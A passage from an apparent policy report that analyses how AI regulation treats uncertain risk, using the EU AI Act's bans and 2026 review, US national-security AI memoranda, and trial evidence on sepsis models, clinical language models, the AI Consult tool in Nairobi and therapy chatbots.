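The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability do take probability into account. In the current text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 5*, the ban on manipulation applies only when a system uses techniques that people cannot perceive or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The system must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be "reasonably likely" to cause it. The ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation has the same condition about harm.

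Under this standard, uncertainty helps the provider. Suppose a chatbot uses deceptive techniques to persuade elderly customers to buy food supplements. The best estimate is that one customer in 200 suffers significant financial harm, but the data are so thin that the rate could be one in ten. A regulator following the upper-bound rule with a limit of one in 100 would refuse the chatbot. An authority applying Article 5, however, would have to argue that significant harm is reasonably likely, which is harder with thin data than with good data. A court might read "reasonably likely" generously, but the wording gives it no reason to accept a lack of data in place of evidence that harm is likely.

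The table includes two bans that the EU added in 2026.

| Ban | What triggers it | Effect of good evidence that a system rarely fails or harms |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring, face scraping, sorting by biometric data, live identification by police, crime prediction from profiles | Conflict with fundamental rights | None |
| Manipulation, exploiting vulnerability | Significant harm that has occurred or is reasonably likely | The ban does not apply if significant harm is unlikely |
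| Emotion recognition at work and in education | Doubtful science, intrusion and unequal power | None |
| Systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | The system's purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | The ban does not apply to a system with another purpose if its safeguards work reliably |

### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education is the best support for reading Article 5 as a response to uncertainty, because the legislators doubted that the technology works. In Recital 44, which the European Commission quotes, they express "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always express them the same way. The legislators name limited reliability, a lack of specificity and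 limited generalisability as key shortcomings. The Commission also cites a 2019 review, led by Lisa Feldman Barrett, of the difficulties of inferring emotion from facial movements.

Only part of this is uncertainty that more evidence could reduce. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people in a call centre are angry, and that a system flags 80% of them but also 20% of their colleagues. It flags 40 angry people and 190 who are not angry, so more than four in five of its alarms are false. If several large studies confirmed those figures, there would be little doubt that the system was bad. The complaints about limited reliability and lack of specificity are mostly about poor performance of this kind, while the complaint about limited generalisability is about uncertainty. If all the studies used office workers in one country, nobody would know how often the system misreads schoolchildren in another,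 but new studies could measure this.

The exemption for medical and safety purposes is hard to explain if doubt about the science was the main reason for banning emotion recognition. The science is no better in a clinic, and misreading a suicidal patient does more harm than misreading a bored clerk. The Commission's narrow interpretation of the exemption partly resolves this difficulty. It takes therapeutic use to mean the use of medical devices that carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, and a separate body of law already requires evidence about these devices. The Commission also suggests a written expert opinion on the particular use as a safeguard.

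The reply is weaker for safety uses, where the Commission asks for necessity, proportionality and safeguards but nothing equivalent to the CE mark. An employer may measure the stress of people who handle dangerous chemicals, provided it does not use the data to judge their performance, but it may not use the same device to look for burnout across the office, even if doing so might help.

The Commission's examples show how little the error rate matters. A call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. A supermarket may use cameras to spot a customer who seems about to commit a robbery, if it has sufficient safeguards and tracks no staff, but it may not check whether its cashiers look happy. A language app that reads emotions is legal for someone learning at home but illegal if a school requires it. The software could be identical in each pair, but employers and schools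 have power over the people they observe, and legislators confined the ban to work and education because of this imbalance. The Commission accepts emotion recognition in role-play for trainee actors and teachers, as long as the results cannot affect their marks.

If a provider ran large trials in every EU country and showed that its system misread the emotions of at most one worker in 100, the uncertainty would be gone but the ban would remain, because Article 5 has no procedure for lifting a ban on such grounds. The legislators' other objection, that these systems intrude on privacy and freedom of thought, would become stronger as the system got better at reading what workers felt.

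Emotion recognition rests on the same doubtful science outside work and education, but there the Act classes it as high-risk and permits it under conditions. Doubt about whether the technology works was enough to justify mandatory requirements, but a ban also required unequal power between the people involved.

### The Commission's first review of the list

The Act requires the European Commission to check every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing. The Commission published its first review, *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, in May 2026. The review is a good test of how officials treat missing evidence, because they had to judge practices whose risks nobody had measured well.

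The Act has criteria for extending the list of high-risk uses but none for adding a ban, so the Commission inferred two from the law's purpose. A practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without falling under an existing ban, and there must be a gap that no other EU legislation fills. Uncertainty about a risk is not a criterion. The Commission writes that a review may be warranted when "substantial evidence" suggests that the present bans miss especially harmful and abusive practices.

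The Commission looked for evidence on whether the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 should change. Most of the national governments that took part saw no need for change and pointed out that there was little concrete data to justify one. A public consultation in the summer of 2025 drew 547 responses, slightly more than 10% of which proposed new bans. The Commission reports that a significant number of respondents found the list sufficient, but it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied. Since the consultation was mainly about the rules for high-risk systems, some who skipped it may have had no opinion on Article 5.

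The Commission took its records of actual harm from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an automated database that draws mostly on news coverage. It contained 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and data protection. About 10% concerned products with their own safety rules, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission also excluded risks that had caused no harm by the time of the report. It closely examined roughly 1,100 incidents, around 30% of the total, and judged about two-thirds of those relevant to Article 5.

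A search like this finds harm that journalists have noticed but misses triage errors that nobody traces back to the tool. The Commission also left out the hypothetical incidents, which removed most of the cases Raman and colleagues designed their proposal for, where serious harm is possible but not yet observed. The Commission acknowledges that the databases are incomplete and unverified, and that many summaries were too short to classify.

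Several respondents wanted a ban on emotion recognition in settings such as migration, where the Act treats it as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need for one, because there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules fail to protect fundamental rights. It marked the subject for further consideration.

Nobody could have supplied that evidence in May 2026, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and so had neither succeeded nor failed. The EU postponed them two months later. The legislators' reasons for the workplace ban also apply at least as well at a border. They worried that emotions look different in different cultures, and border officials deal with people from many cultures. They also worried about unequal power, and an asylum seeker has less power over an official than most employees have over a manager.

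A lack of evidence counted against a ban here, the opposite of the Berkeley proposal's approach. The Commission reasoned similarly about the high-risk list. It found "scant evidence" for adding AI that decides on firearms and driving licences, and limited evidence that AI for independent study poses a high risk. It chose to keep monitoring therapy chatbots.

The Commission's position is more defensible than this contrast suggests. It refused a ban on emotion recognition at borders, but the high-risk requirements will eventually apply to that use. The Commission also stresses that it was reviewing a law hardly anyone had yet enforced. Missing evidence does not always favour the industry either, because the Commission must demonstrate that a use no longer poses a high risk before removing it from the high-risk list. Whoever wants to change a classification, in either direction, has to provide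 the evidence. For a use already on the high-risk list, such as credit scoring, a lack of evidence therefore justifies neither a ban nor looser conditions.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

The review did find one gap. Many incidents involved AI systems that produce naked or sexually explicit images of real people, including children, without their consent. The European Commission concluded that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability did not cover these systems, because they do not manipulate the behaviour of the victims, who may not even know that the images exist.

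Parliament and Council closed the gap in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). In the recitals, the legislators refer to the "widespread use" of these systems and describe the images as sexual violence and abuse. They acted because the harm was severe and already common, not because the risks were uncertain.

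The wording of the bans comes much closer to the Berkeley proposal. As adopted by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, they prohibit providers from marketing a system whose purpose is to generate such material. They also prohibit marketing a system with a different purpose, such as a general image generator, if its design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, so editing holiday photographs with a poorly protected generator is legal.

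The provider's position therefore depends on how well the safeguards work. According to the recitals, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output. A provider that has never tested its filters will find this hard to show. The legislators did not put a number on "reliably" or "sufficiently". If testers make 1,000 attempts to obtain a forbidden image and all of them fail, the safeguards' failure rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000. At that rate, a service that receives 10,000 such requests a day would produce about 30 images a day. The true figure could be higher still, because testers may be less inventive than the people who want the images.

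The rule also has two features that the Purpose Limitation passage lacks. First, a provider can bring a general image generator within the law by adding safeguards that work. Second, the rule allows testers to collect evidence. Testing a system for child abuse material might itself be a crime, so the legislators specified that the ban should not prevent legitimate evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) where national law provides a defence.

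The attention to safeguards answers some of the criticism made before the vote. AlgorithmWatch warned in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that a ban could reach too far, especially for open-source systems, and argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse or break into their systems. Others thought the ban too narrow. It protects only identifiable people, and the women's rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz objects in Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers but Enforcement Remains Unclear* that this sets a higher threshold for protecting victims.

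The ban is a limited precedent for healthcare or lending. Legislators had little reason not to be strict, because nobody loses anything of value when an image generator refuses to undress a stranger, whereas patients may die if a hospital goes without a triage tool. Rules for those sectors could still take the same form, requiring the provider of a useful system to demonstrate that a specified harm is under control.

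### Precaution, severity or values

Raman and colleagues cite Article 5 as a precedent, and so treat it as a precautionary measure even though it is not labelled one. In their favour, the legislators banned whole practices without a method for calculating risk, and in Recital 44 they gave scientific doubt as a reason. But precaution in EU law rests on a risk assessment, as Gil Gasiola and colleagues note, so one would expect a precautionary measure to change as the science does. Most of the Article 5 bans would stand whatever scientists found about accuracy, and the Commission does not ask about uncertainty when it considers new ones.

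Gil Gasiola and colleagues instead propose a severity-first reading, in which a regulator first asks how bad the harm would be and estimates probabilities only for harms above some cutoff. Suppose practice A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, and practice B has a 1 in 5 chance of doing 10 units. The expected harm is 1 unit for A and 2 for B, so a regulator who multiplies severity by probability would worry more about B. A severity-first regulator with a cutoff of 100 units would consider only A.

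This reading fits the structure of the Act well. The ban on live identification by police is based only on how severe the intrusion is, while the bans on manipulation and exploitation add probability as a second test. A calculation of expected risk alone would have allowed severe but improbable harms that the Act forbids. The reading also explains the medical exemption from the emotion recognition ban. Gil Gasiola and colleagues argue that the intrusion is still excessive in medical uses, but that the purpose is important enough to move them from prohibited to high-risk.

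For the gravest harms, putting severity first has nearly the same practical effect as purpose limitation, because a regulator who does not need to know the probability of harm is not delayed by uncertainty about it. The two approaches differ when the probability has been measured and is tiny. The use then passes the Berkeley test, but under the severity-first reading the regulator may still impose mandatory requirements, even though the low probability may lower the use's classification. Severity alone also cannot explain why the Act permits AI in medicine, where mistakes can kill people, so Gil Gasiola and colleagues must also appeal to the benefits of the purpose.

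A third reading comes from *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (2023), an article on the Commission's original proposal by the legal scholars Ljupcho Grozdanovski and Jérôme De Cooman. It argues that the Commission defined the Act's risk categories by reference to fundamental rights and made little use of empirical knowledge. This is the best description of the original list, because nobody measured the risks it was meant to reflect. It describes the 2026 review less well, because the Commission asked for facts in that review. Emotion recognition at work was prohibited because of doubts about the science and concern for workers. Emotion recognition at borders raises the same doubts and a similar concern, but it was left off the list for lack of data.

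The original list in Article 5 rests mainly on values, while additions now also need evidence of a gap. A regulator seeking to add a medical or financial use would have to argue that it conflicts with fundamental rights or point to recorded harm. A wide confidence interval around the risk estimate would not support either argument.

### The American framework and its replacement

The American precedent has a clearer rule about insufficient evidence, though mostly outside its list of prohibited uses. The October 2024 *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* covered AI in the national security systems of federal agencies, including the Pentagon and the intelligence services. The government was in effect the deployer, so it was restricting its own conduct and did not have to justify the limits to private firms or their customers.

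The framework prohibited uses that broke the law or posed "unacceptable levels of risk", without giving figures for probability or severity. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone. They could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, or remove humans from decisions critical to the use of nuclear weapons. Most of these bans protected a right or kept a human responsible, and they would have applied regardless of test results. The ban on inferring emotions had an exception for lawful and justified reasons, such as the health of consenting staff, similar to the EU's exemption.

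One item differed in that agencies could use AI to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, but only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. This is almost exactly purpose limitation as Raman and colleagues describe it, since the use is forbidden while the evidence is inadequate and permitted once it is adequate. However, the framework did not define "rigorous" or state how accurate the estimates had to be.

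A similar rule covered a much larger group of "high-impact" uses, which included identifying people in real time from biometric data for military or police action. Agencies had to test such a system in realistic conditions until they could confirm that it worked and that its risks were under control, "or else the agency should not use the AI system". They also had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and could not use it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. The framework encouraged closely monitored pilots for the last stage of testing. The Berkeley passage lacks much of this, including a comparison with existing methods and a way to gather the evidence. The testing rule was therefore a better precedent than the list of forbidden uses a few pages earlier, which Raman and colleagues cited.

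It also had a large loophole. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these minimum practices for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if they found that the practice would unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency could therefore lift the bar on untested systems when it most wanted to use one.

The framework no longer has its legal foundation. It implemented a section of National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in the same month. President Trump replaced that memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance". The new text does not name the framework, but the framework very likely counts as associated guidance because it existed to implement the old memorandum.

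NSPM-11 has a much shorter list of prohibitions. National security agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The public text has no equivalent to the bans on inferring emotions or on untested casualty estimates. It requires rigorous testing and evaluation but does not say that an agency must forgo a system it has not tested sufficiently. Some of the detail was to come in other documents, because President Trump ordered a new policy on the governance of AI in national security systems within 90 days and a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

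Observers disagree about how much changed. The privacy organisation EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum has no equivalent of the framework's prohibited and high-impact uses and gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights. Nguyen and Horowitz are less critical in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, because both presidents made commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. On barred uses, EPIC has the stronger argument, because a commander's general responsibility does not settle whether thin test results rule a system out.

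The memorandum also makes it harder for suppliers to impose limits. Agencies must ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system their missions depend on. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. This follows the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted its contract to exclude lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set such limits, and he wants Congress to do it.

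## Healthcare: what trials and validation studies show

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is hard to recognise early, and hundreds of American hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing it. One of the most popular tools comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical records software. Outside researchers have tested the tool repeatedly since its release in 2018, and their results show how uncertain the risk of a medical AI tool can be and how far testing reduces that uncertainty.

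### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Researchers usually summarise the accuracy of such a model with the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) put it at 0.63, based on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

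Chance does not explain the gap, because the 95% interval around the Michigan figure ran only from 0.62 to 0.64. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, points to two choices Epic made. The company identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic's test could therefore count the model as successful when it flagged patients whose doctors had already recognized the sepsis. Testing ten times as many patients in the same way would have narrowed the interval around Epic's figure but left the figure just as misleading.

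The model also did little to help patients in Michigan. It raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays, but only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it missed 67% and identified 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly.

According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

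Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems.

| Who tested the model | AUC, first version | AUC, second version |
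|---|---|---|
| Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Michigan researchers, 2018–19 data | 0.63 | not yet released |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |

This time the developer's figures held up, and the second version did better than the first at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. The share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from 13% to 26% across the hospitals. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

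*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern across 34 studies of many different models. The average AUC is 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.887 to 0.933. The prediction interval, the range in which the AUC of a comparable model would probably fall in a new hospital, is seven times as wide, from 0.660 to 0.983. Further studies will narrow the confidence interval, but they won't reduce the differences between hospitals that widen the prediction interval. A regulator deciding whether one hospital may use one model needs the prediction interval.

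Testing a model in the hospital itself quickly removes most of this uncertainty. Michigan's part of the study by Wong and colleagues took four months and estimated the AUC to within about 0.01. A hospital can run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to anyone, so no patient is exposed to its mistakes. A sensible restriction would therefore require each hospital to keep a sepsis model's alerts off until it has finished a silent test.

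Imposing that condition is easier before hospitals adopt a tool than afterwards. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care and could not turn them off. In decision theory, this kind of irreversibility makes waiting valuable. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan results.

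None of these AUCs measures risk as the AI Act defines it, because an AUC does not measure how many patients are harmed when the model is wrong. A missed case does no extra harm if a nurse notices it anyway, and a false alarm may take a minute of someone's attention or lead to a needless course of antibiotics. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths. After eight years of use, the model's accuracy in several hospitals is well known, but its effect on patients is much less certain.

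### Language models and the people who use them

A language model's effect depends even more on its user, who has to describe the problem, judge the reply and decide whether to act on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which Goh and colleagues gave difficult written cases to 50 doctors. The median score was 76% for doctors who could consult GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 percentage points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

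The doctors with GPT-4 therefore had access to better answers than they gave. Goh and colleagues did not test why, but they suggest that the doctors wrote poor prompts, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas.

Other trials found clear gains. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial with 92 doctors in which GPT-4 raised scores for managing patients by 6.5 points, though each case took about two minutes longer. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a much larger effect among 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model put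 the correct diagnosis first, and none of those without it did. Students may gain more than doctors because they start out knowing less and have fewer settled opinions.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found that language models did not help members of the public assess medical scenarios. Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 people in Britain to decide what might be wrong in such scenarios and where to seek care. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Neither the models' scores on standard medical examinations nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

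A benchmark score leaves the risk in use so uncertain because it measures only how often a model is right when it has all the relevant facts. Suppose that figure is 95%. If users supply those facts 70% of the time and act on correct advice 70% of the time, they reach the right answer this way in 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 47% of cases. If both user rates are 95%, the result is 86%. A perfect model would raise the 47% to just 49%, because nearly all the loss comes from users not supplying the facts or not acting on correct advice.

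Most benchmarks also start from a written case that already contains the relevant facts. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 such cases. The models did best on final diagnosis and treatment, and worst on differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. A person at home with a new pain is at that stage. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, found that the chatbots did not consistently give appropriate guidance in emergencies.

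Many of these trials used models that are now long outdated. A better model might ask for the missing facts itself, which would make its users' skill matter less. Regulators therefore have a good reason not to bar current products based on old results, but they would still need to find out how people fare with the current ones. They could test this fairly easily, because volunteers can work through invented cases with no patient at risk. A regulator could reasonably require such a test for every major new version before a company offers it for medical advice.

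Hardly any evidence exists on triage tools. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four studies, all of tools that used fixed rules rather than machine learning. One study, of a Dutch app, recruited 4,456 people but could assess safety for only 126.

### What a bar would have cost in Nairobi

The best evidence on what patients might lose if an AI tool were barred comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and often work without a doctor to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must open a red warning before continuing, but they may ignore its advice.

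*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. On follow-up calls, however, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI, so the randomised trial that followed was an important check.

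In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, a decision support tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The results came out in summer 2026. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But the two groups were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

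If a regulator required care with the tool to be no worse than care without it, AI Consult would pass under the mean rule but fail under the upper-bound rule, because the odds of failure could be up to 8% higher with the tool. The Purpose Limitation passage covers this kind of case.

Barring the tool could lead to many more treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Penda records over 1,000 visits a day. If the estimate held for all of them, a year without the tool would mean about 1,800 extra treatment failures, with a range from about 4,700 extra to about 370 fewer. The model costs four cents per patient, less than the tool saved on antibiotics.

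The formula from decision theory gives a clearer answer than the upper-bound rule. If the trial is the only evidence, the probability that AI Consult increases treatment failures is between 6% and 7%. A regulator should then refuse it only if a wrong approval is at least 14 times as bad as a wrong refusal. That is hard to believe, because both errors lead to the same outcome, a patient whose treatment fails.

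The trial is less reassuring about the gravest harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalised, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. With so few events, the probability that AI Consult makes them more common is about 30%, and a regulator who considered a wrong approval three times as bad as a wrong refusal would refuse. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but in their discussion they warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events, and they decided not to extend the trial.

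Only clinics that use the tool can supply those patients, because old records cannot show how clinicians respond to its advice. In the trial, experts judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in fewer than one in five cases, and the experts thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

Penda's staff had earlier audited 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess, but a clean result from such a small sample proves little. By the rule of three, the true rate of unsafe advice could still have been 3%. When experts later reviewed the 1,000 red warnings from the second version, they judged 11 pieces of advice clearly unsafe and another 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. An audit of 99 cases has a one in three chance of missing a fault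 that occurs in 1.1% of cases.

A two-week trial can also miss some of the benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Over the longer term, clinicians might depend on the tool and lose skill. But early signs at Penda suggest that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes, since the share of visits with an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35% among those who had the tool.

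### Therapy chatbots

At Penda, a trained clinician stands between the model and the patient. Therapy chatbots usually talk to patients directly, and some of those patients are suicidal. But hundreds of millions of people cannot get adequate mental health care, according to *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*.

The first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI gave promising results. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of generative AI in mental health, reports that Heinz and colleagues studied 210 people with conditions such as depression and anxiety, and that treatment lasted a month. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point questionnaire among those who used the chatbot and by 2.6 points among those on a waiting list. Patients also rated their relationship with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

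This is good evidence of a short-term benefit but weak evidence of safety, because only 106 people used the chatbot. Even if none of them had come to serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be about 2.8%, or 28,000 people for a service with a million users. The researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in, which a company with a million users may not do. Drop-out from digital treatments can reach 96% when no human guides the patient, so results from a closely supervised month may not predict what happens in ordinary use.

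Comparing a therapy chatbot with a waiting list also favours the chatbot, because people who cannot use one may well confide in a general chatbot instead. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or a group that only filled in questionnaires. Regulators need this comparison, but a trial with about 60 people in each group can reveal little about rare harms.

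Illinois responded to this uncertainty by reserving therapy for licensed professionals under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025. They may use AI for paperwork and other supporting tasks, but not let it conduct therapy with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. The law has no procedure for approving a chatbot that does well in a large trial, so better evidence would not lift the ban.

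The Act also exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. A company cannot offer a chatbot as a therapist even if it runs trials to show that the chatbot works, but a general chatbot that makes no such claim can probably still discuss depression with users. The law therefore restricts the wrong product if the main worry is untested advice to vulnerable people.

After a member state asked whether these self-help chatbots should count as high-risk, the European Commission considered them in its May 2026 review. It accepted that they could damage people's mental health, but decided to monitor them closely and collect further evidence "in the coming years". It pointed to rules that already cover some of them. Chatbots marketed for a specific mental health condition are probably medical devices, the most harmful chatbots may fall under the bans on manipulation and on exploiting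 vulnerability, and those that recognise emotions may be high-risk. Others mainly have to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

The Commission's plan depends on evidence from trials that the providers of the remaining chatbots have no duty to run. Even if that evidence appeared, the Commission would find it hard to act on it, because on its own authority it can add high-risk uses only within the eight areas that the AI Act lists. Healthcare as such is not one of them, and the Commission need not review the areas until August 2028.

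The Illinois ban and EU medical device law both apply according to what a provider says its product is for. A provider can avoid either by describing its chatbot as a wellbeing tool, although the description does not change the risk to users.

California's later law deals with this better. Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support, whether or not the provider calls them therapy. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those counts will not show whether the chatbots help or harm people, since a high number could mean that many users are in crisis or that the filter is sensitive. But they will give the state data it did not have before, and people can keep using the chatbots while the state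 collects it.

The trial evidence supports a rule narrower than Illinois's ban and stricter than the Commission's monitoring. Heinz and colleagues tested a chatbot under human supervision. A regulator could allow therapy chatbots only under such supervision and require providers to count serious harms, then relax the supervision if the upper bound on the rate of those harms fell far enough.

### How medical device law treats uncertain risk

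The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already bars a manufacturer from selling a device until it has shown that the remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients. Before approval, the manufacturer can test the device on patients in a supervised clinical investigation. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting data from actual use and update its assessment.

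The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also weighs probable benefit against probable risk. In 2019 it published guidance on how much uncertainty to accept in these decisions. It may accept more uncertainty when patients have few alternatives, for example, and may let a manufacturer gather some of the data after approval. In November 2025 one of its advisory committees discussed devices that use generative AI to treat mental illness, none of which the agency had yet authorised.

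Both systems bar a new device until there is evidence, as the Berkeley proposal would, but they weigh benefits from the start and give the manufacturer a set way to lift the bar. AI Consult would be a reasonable candidate for approval with required follow-up, because the evidence of benefit is moderate, the possible harm is small on the outcome the trial measured best, and only wider use can show whether it causes rare harms.

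Approval alone would not have shown how well Epic's model works in a given hospital, because a notified body or the FDA judges a product for a whole market. Singh concluded from the Michigan results that clinical software needs more oversight, and that hospitals need models that outsiders can easily test and switch off. Patients need tools like this to be both licensed as products and tested in each hospital.

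The EU's AI Act adds requirements to those in device law, such as rules on the quality of training data. In their July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed these requirements until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. They moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly, but did not move medical devices. Emergency triage tools also appear in the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, for which the requirements start eight months earlier.

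To reduce duplication, the amendments let the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law already protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027 and may not lower the overall level of protection. Manufacturers will go through device law's assessment procedure, which will include the AI Act's requirements.

Two other changes affect uncertain risks more directly. Providers of AI in medical devices may now use the Act's rules for testing high-risk systems in real conditions before sale, which gives them another way to learn how people use a tool. But the postponement enlarges an exemption for older products. A system on the market before August 2028 will have to meet the new requirements only if its design later changes significantly, though one meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore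 keep using a sepsis model bought in July 2028 without its provider ever having to meet the requirements.

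## Lending: what statistical studies and audits show

A bank cannot easily test a credit scoring model, because it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. A hospital, by contrast, can run a sepsis model without showing doctors its predictions and learn within months how often it is wrong, because doctors eventually find out which patients had sepsis.

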